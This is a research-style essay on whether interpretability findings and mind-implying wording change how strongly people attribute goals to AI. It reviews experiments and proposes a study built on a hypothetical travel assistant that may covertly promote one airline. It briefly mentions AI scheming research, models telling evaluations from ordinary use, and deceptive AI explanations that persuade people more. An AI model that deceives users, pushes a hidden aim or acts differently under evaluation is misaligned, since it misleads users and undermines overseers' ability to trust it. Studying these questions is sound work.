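Technical detail could lead people to attribute fewer goals to an AI system by making it look like mere machinery. The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished three stances people can take towards anything that behaves in complicated ways. Someone playing against a chess computer can think about the currents in its chips (the physical stance), what its designers built it to do (the design stance), or what it wants, such as to protect its queen (the intentional stance). Interpretability findings describe vectors, layers and directions, so they invite the physical stance. A reader who has just learned that an answer came from a long series of multiplications may find it silly to ask what the system wanted.

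If technical detail leads readers to attribute fewer goals to an AI only because it sounds mechanical, they are making a mistake, even if the lower rating happens to be right. People's goals depend on physical processes too. The headline about obese teenagers' brains and their willpower presents the same false choice between physical and psychological explanations.

Internal evidence could also lead people to attribute more goals to AI by making a claimed goal look measured and therefore real, as brain scans did in press stories about fatty food. Many people say loosely that their phone "wants" to update. If they read that researchers have found a pattern for wanting approval inside a model, they may start to use the word literally.

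People readily attribute goals to objects. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) cites Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel's 1944 experiments, in which people attributed beliefs, desires and intentions to moving shapes. *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior* (2024) found that people do the same with self-driving cars. Some researchers consider this a benefit. *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable* (2025) says that one way explanations can create trust is by helping users see AI systems as agents with beliefs and goals.

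### The same fact in mental and neutral words

Hindennach, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Mindful Explanations*, ran the closest test of wording. They first searched for verbs that imply a mind in 3,533 articles on explainable AI, the field that develops ways to explain AI systems' decisions to people. Some were established metaphors, such as "learns" or "predicts". Others, such as "consider", implied awareness and had no agreed technical meaning. A third group implied agency, as when a model "made a decision".

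The team then gave 199 people a story about a farming company whose AI model chooses a new fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater, and many people fall ill. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether the model was aware of the potential outcome. Two of the five versions featured a human-like robot called Jarvis, and the other three described an ordinary AI model.

| Version | Description of the model | Rated awareness, compared with no explanation |
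|---|---|---|
| No explanation | Nothing added | – |
| Mental words | The model can make decisions, and it considers the pollution. | +0.84 standard deviations (0.41 to 1.28) |
| Neutral words | The model takes in agricultural data and calculates which fertiliser maximises the yield. Information about the pollution influences its output. | +0.23 (−0.20 to 0.67) |

Both descriptions convey that information about the pollution affected the model's choice, but mental words raised ratings of the model's awareness by about 0.6 standard deviations more than neutral ones. With roughly 40 people per version, the margin of error is about 0.4 standard deviations either way. Contrary to the machinery prediction, the neutral description didn't lower awareness ratings below those for the version without an explanation, though the interval still allows a small drop.

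Participants rated awareness, which is not a goal, and they may only have repeated what the story told them, because "the model considers this" nearly answers the question. They rated Jarvis's awareness 2.7 standard deviations lower when the story said he did not know about the pollution than when it said he knew. The story also mentions an aim, to increase the yield, but nobody asked participants whether they thought of it as the model's own.

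Hindennach and colleagues also conclude that mental words conceal the responsibility of the people who built the system. After learning that the AI experts had known about the side effects, most participants held the model less responsible, but those who had read the mental description did not. The estimate behind this exception is 0.46 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.17 to 1.08, so it is much less certain than the effect on awareness.

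Research on AI behaviour often uses words that suggest a mind. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) criticises papers on AI scheming, the covert pursuit of a system's own aims, for descriptions that imply beliefs and goals. In one of these papers, researchers showed models transcripts and asked whether each came from an evaluation. They called the ability to answer correctly "evaluation awareness". Saying only that the models could tell tests from ordinary conversations would report the same result while suggesting less of a mind.

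However, readers may infer goals even from neutral descriptions. *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods* (2022) argues that an explanation's success depends on what the reader understands from it, and that people understand behaviour through everyday concepts. Someone who reads that a direction in the activations "increases recommendations of one brand" may take this to mean that the model wants to sell that brand.

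### Explaining the machinery

One study has tested the machinery prediction more closely. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 470 US adults without expertise in computing to watch one of three videos, each under five minutes long, or no video. The "machine" video explained how a language model generates text, the "tool" video described the tasks it suits, and the "companion" video presented it as a social partner with agency and intentions. The three videos correspond to Dennett's three stances. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how far language models have each of 40 mental capacities, such as remembering things, feeling tired or having intentions.

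| Video | Average over the 40 capacities |
|---|---|
| None | 2.44 |
| Machine or tool | about 2.38 |
| Companion | 2.76 |

The middle figure follows from the paper's other averages. The companion video raised ratings by about 0.4 standard deviations, and the effect remained when the researchers left out the five capacities the video mentioned. The machine and tool videos together changed ratings by about −0.06 points (95% confidence interval roughly −0.24 to 0.13). Explaining the machinery therefore had no detectable effect, but a modest fall would also fit the data.

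The ratings that matter most here had little room to fall. The statistical analysis grouped "having intentions" with free will and self-awareness, and people who had not seen the companion video gave language models an average of 1.62 on that group, near the bottom of the scale. Readers of a news story about one system that has just misled a customer might start with a higher rating, which technical detail could then lower.

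Watching any of the videos also made people more confident in their ratings (4.95 compared with 4.47 without a video). Technical detail might therefore make people's opinions about a system's goals harder to change without changing them.

When the team repeated the experiment nine months later with 604 people, again only the companion video raised ratings. This time, participants also answered factual questions with help from a fictional language model called Theta, which contradicted itself in half of its answers. The videos did not change how often people accepted Theta's answers overall, but people who had watched the machine video accepted the self-contradictory ones less often (57%, compared with 62% across all groups). A technical account may therefore affect how carefully people read a system's output without changing what they think the system is.

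Among people who had watched the companion video or the tool video, those who did these tasks before rating language models gave lower ratings for cognitive capacities, such as reasoning and knowing things (5.41 compared with 5.83 for the companion video, and 4.79 compared with 5.33 for the tool video). This exploratory analysis suggests that watching a system make mistakes for a few minutes can undo part of a description's effect.

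### Pictures and earlier opinions

Nobody seems to have tested whether a picture of a model's activations changes goal attribution. Brain images made a text about the brain hardly any more persuasive. But *Explanation-Based Human Debugging of NLP Models* (2021) mentions research in which some users trusted explanations of AI systems too much, partly because the visualisations were appealing.

Unlike a brain scan, a picture of activations can also often be read by a layperson. Researchers commonly highlight the words in a text that a pattern responds to. If a pattern labelled "deception" responds to "secret" in a recipe for a secret sauce, anyone can see that the label is too strong. A clear picture could therefore give people good reason to attribute fewer goals to an AI, while a coloured chart of layers and numbers might only make a claim about its goals look scientific.

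Readers' existing beliefs will probably affect how they interpret evidence about a model's internals, as they did with brain research on the death penalty and abortion. Someone who thinks language models are fancy autocomplete can take a chart of activations as proof that they are only numbers, while someone who fears them can take the same chart as proof of a hidden goal. If these reactions are about equally common, the average number of goals people attribute to AI will not change. Many people will also have formed an impression from talking to a chatbot. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) argues that fluent, personalised conversation can make computation look like understanding, intention or care.

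### Explanations with nothing in them

In a small experiment, even an explanation that carried no information raised people's trust in an AI system. The idea goes back to a 1978 study in which Ellen Langer and colleagues asked people in line for a photocopier to let someone go ahead of them to copy five pages. When the person gave no reason, 60% agreed. This rose to 94% when the person claimed to be in a rush, and to 93% when the reason was "because I have to make copies", which added no information. Psychologists call such a reason placebic.

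In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) tested empty explanations in an app that recommends meals. Thirty people with IT backgrounds used it to plan a diet for an imaginary mother who dislikes salad. One group received real explanations of how the app used her details, and another received empty ones, such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm."

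| | No explanation | Empty explanation | Real explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted the algorithm and its recommendations | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Chose the salad that the app recommended for lunch | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

Eiband and colleagues had ten people per group and report only descriptive results. On one trust question, the gap between 2 and 9 people out of ten would rarely arise by chance (p ≈ 0.006), though most of the other trust questions showed smaller gaps. The difference in salads could be due to chance (p ≈ 0.09).

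A larger follow-up study had less alarming results. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, had 189 people learn to choose the best age to start drawing US Social Security payments. After each practice question, an AI agent gave one group a useful explanation, for example that a person with a long lifespan should file later to get larger monthly payments. A second group got a circular explanation like those used in the neuroscience experiments, such as that filing at 70 produces the most benefits for this individual. A third group got no explanation.

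On a later test, people's choices were wrong by an average of 2.52 years after useful explanations, 3.05 after empty ones and 2.87 after none. People learned nothing from the empty explanations, but they were about as satisfied with the agent that gave them as with the agent that gave useful ones (a difference of 0.04 standard deviations). Only one of the three questions behind this rating was about the explanations, and the other two were about whether people enjoyed the agent. The group without explanations rated only the practice section, and people given empty explanations were no more satisfied with that section than this group was.

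Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019), in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, found that people underestimated an image classifier's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to them. Shymanski and colleagues describe a study in which empty explanations increased trust only if people thought a human had given them.

These studies make it plausible that some readers will accept internal evidence without noticing that it explains nothing. They are a poor guide to whether people will attribute goals to AI, because people can attribute more of a mind to an AI while trusting it less. In the first experiment by Chen and colleagues, people who had watched the companion video attributed the most mental capacities to language models, but trusted the models' output less than people who had watched the tool video (4.31 compared with 4.77).

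### What carries over from the brain experiments

The same experimental design could test claims about AI goals, with an irrelevant sentence about activations replacing the one about the frontal lobe. But a claim that a model has a goal is open to dispute, unlike the findings in most of those experiments. The small average effect of neuroscience on agreement (0.09 standard deviations) is therefore a better guide to the likely result than its larger effect on satisfaction (0.28).

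Interpretability evidence may also have less effect because people seem to regard the brain as the proper cause of human behaviour, but few regard the middle layers of a language model that way. An irrelevant sentence about those layers may be no more persuasive than the sentences about genes and quantum mechanics were.

The labels, on the other hand, could make the effect larger, because "deception" implies wrongdoing in a way that "frontal lobe" does not. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) points out that deceiving is usually taken to require an intention, and lying to require a belief as well, and that it is highly controversial whether even the most advanced models have either. A reader who takes the label at face value therefore accepts that the model has an intention. The paper also describes a weaker usage, in which a model deceives if it persistently gives answers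 that predictably mislead people, whatever its internal motivations. Researchers may use the word in this weaker sense while the public understands it in the usual one.

Beliefs can shift when the explanation itself argues for a claim. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing* (2024) found that such systems persuade people more than honest ones do and can strengthen belief in misinformation. In *When AI Persuades* (2026), people who said they based their trust on the explanation trusted misleading explanations about as much as honest ones.

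On this evidence, neutral technical detail will probably change goal attribution very little, and mental labels will probably increase it. The guess about labels depends mostly on the fertiliser story, which had about 40 readers per version, who were asked about awareness.

### An experiment that could settle it

A direct test would describe the same behaviour to all participants and vary only the internal evidence. Suppose an AI travel assistant recommends the airline Norfly in eight out of ten searches, although another airline is cheaper. It may aim to promote Norfly, or it may have an old price list. Everyone reads the claim that it aims to promote Norfly, followed by one of four texts of equal length.

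| Group | Text after the claim |
|---|---|
| No internal evidence | A remark about how travel assistants display their results. |
| Irrelevant evidence, neutral words | Parts of the model's middle layers that process airline names were active when it made the recommendation. |
| Irrelevant evidence, mental words | Parts of the model's middle layers with which it thinks about airlines were active when it made up its mind. |
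| Diagnostic evidence | The model's activations contained the current prices. Removing one direction made it recommend the cheapest flight and stop leaving out bad reviews of Norfly. Removing other directions of equal strength changed nothing. |

The evidence in the second and third groups is irrelevant because a model has to process airline names whether it is promoting Norfly or using old prices. The diagnostic evidence counts against the old-price explanation, since the model had the right prices, and it connects two different ways of favouring Norfly to one direction. It is worded neutrally so that the effect of mental words doesn't confound the comparison with the second group.

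Participants would answer three questions:

- How satisfying is the explanation, from −3 to +3?
- How likely is it, from 0% to 100%, that the assistant aims to promote Norfly?
- If a customer pastes in the current prices, in how many of the next ten searches will it still recommend Norfly?

The third question tests whether people expect the assistant to act on the goal they attribute to it. An assistant with an old price list should switch to the cheapest airline once it has the new prices, while one that aims to promote Norfly should mostly keep recommending Norfly. If mental words raise answers to the second question but don't change answers to the third, they probably affect how people talk about the assistant more than what they expect it to do.

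Each participant should read only one version. The researchers should also ask participants about their general views on AI, preferably some days earlier, to see whether sceptics and worriers react in opposite directions.

The number of people needed in each group, for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations between two groups, is approximately

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² = 15.7 / d²

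Here 1.96 is the usual threshold for significance and 0.84 is the extra margin that gives 80% power.

| Expected difference | People per group | All four groups |
|---|---|---|
| 0.61 (mental compared with neutral words in the fertiliser story) | 42 | 170 |
| 0.28 (neuroscience and satisfaction) | 200 | 800 |
| 0.09 (neuroscience and agreement) | 1,940 | 7,760 |

The first row is probably too optimistic, because first estimates tend to shrink. The gap between the other two means that an experiment planned around satisfaction could be too small to detect an effect on goal attribution. With 200 people per group, an effect of 0.09 on goal attribution would reach significance only about 15% of the time. The researchers would most likely find that internal evidence makes explanations more satisfying, find no significant effect on goal attribution, and conclude too quickly that internal evidence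 doesn't change people's beliefs.

Correcting for three planned comparisons raises the required sample by about a third, from 200 to roughly 270 people per group, and from 1,940 to roughly 2,590. Someone who doubts both predictions would want to show that neutral evidence makes no difference larger than 0.1 standard deviations in either direction, which takes about 1,700 people per group. It would make sense to test the wording first with a few hundred people per group, and to pay for thousands only if the answer is still unclear.

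### When a rise is justified

People who read the diagnostic evidence ought to become more confident that the assistant has the goal. Their confidence is inflated only if it rises more than the evidence supports, so the researchers need to know how strong the evidence is. They could train 50 models to promote Norfly, give 50 ordinary models an old price list, and run the same internal tests on all of them. If the diagnostic result appeared in 40 of the first 50 and 10 of the second, it would be four times as likely in a model with the goal as in one without it.

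If the group without internal evidence gives the goal an average probability of 30%, the odds are 3 to 7. The diagnostic evidence multiplies those odds by four, to 12 to 7, so readers who see it should average about 63%. If they average 80%, about 33 points of the rise are justified and 17 are inflation. The irrelevant evidence would appear in all 100 models, so the two groups that see it should stay at 30%, and any rise is inflation. The calculation is approximate because readers start from different probabilities, but an error of 17 points would still be obvious.

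Training the models also gives the prediction question a correct answer, because the researchers can paste in the current prices and count the outcomes. They could then add a fifth group, which reads diagnostic evidence from a model with an old price list. Readers who understand that the evidence points to old prices should become less confident in the goal. Without this group, a rise after the diagnostic text might only mean that detailed evidence impresses people whatever it shows. *Explanation-Based Human Debugging of NLP Models* reports a similar effect on trust, where explanations of low-quality models lowered people's trust because they revealed the models' weaknesses.

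The same figures would also reveal the opposite mistake. Readers who stay at 30% after seeing the diagnostic evidence, because directions and layers sound like mere machinery, underestimate the probability that the assistant has the goal by about 33 percentage points.
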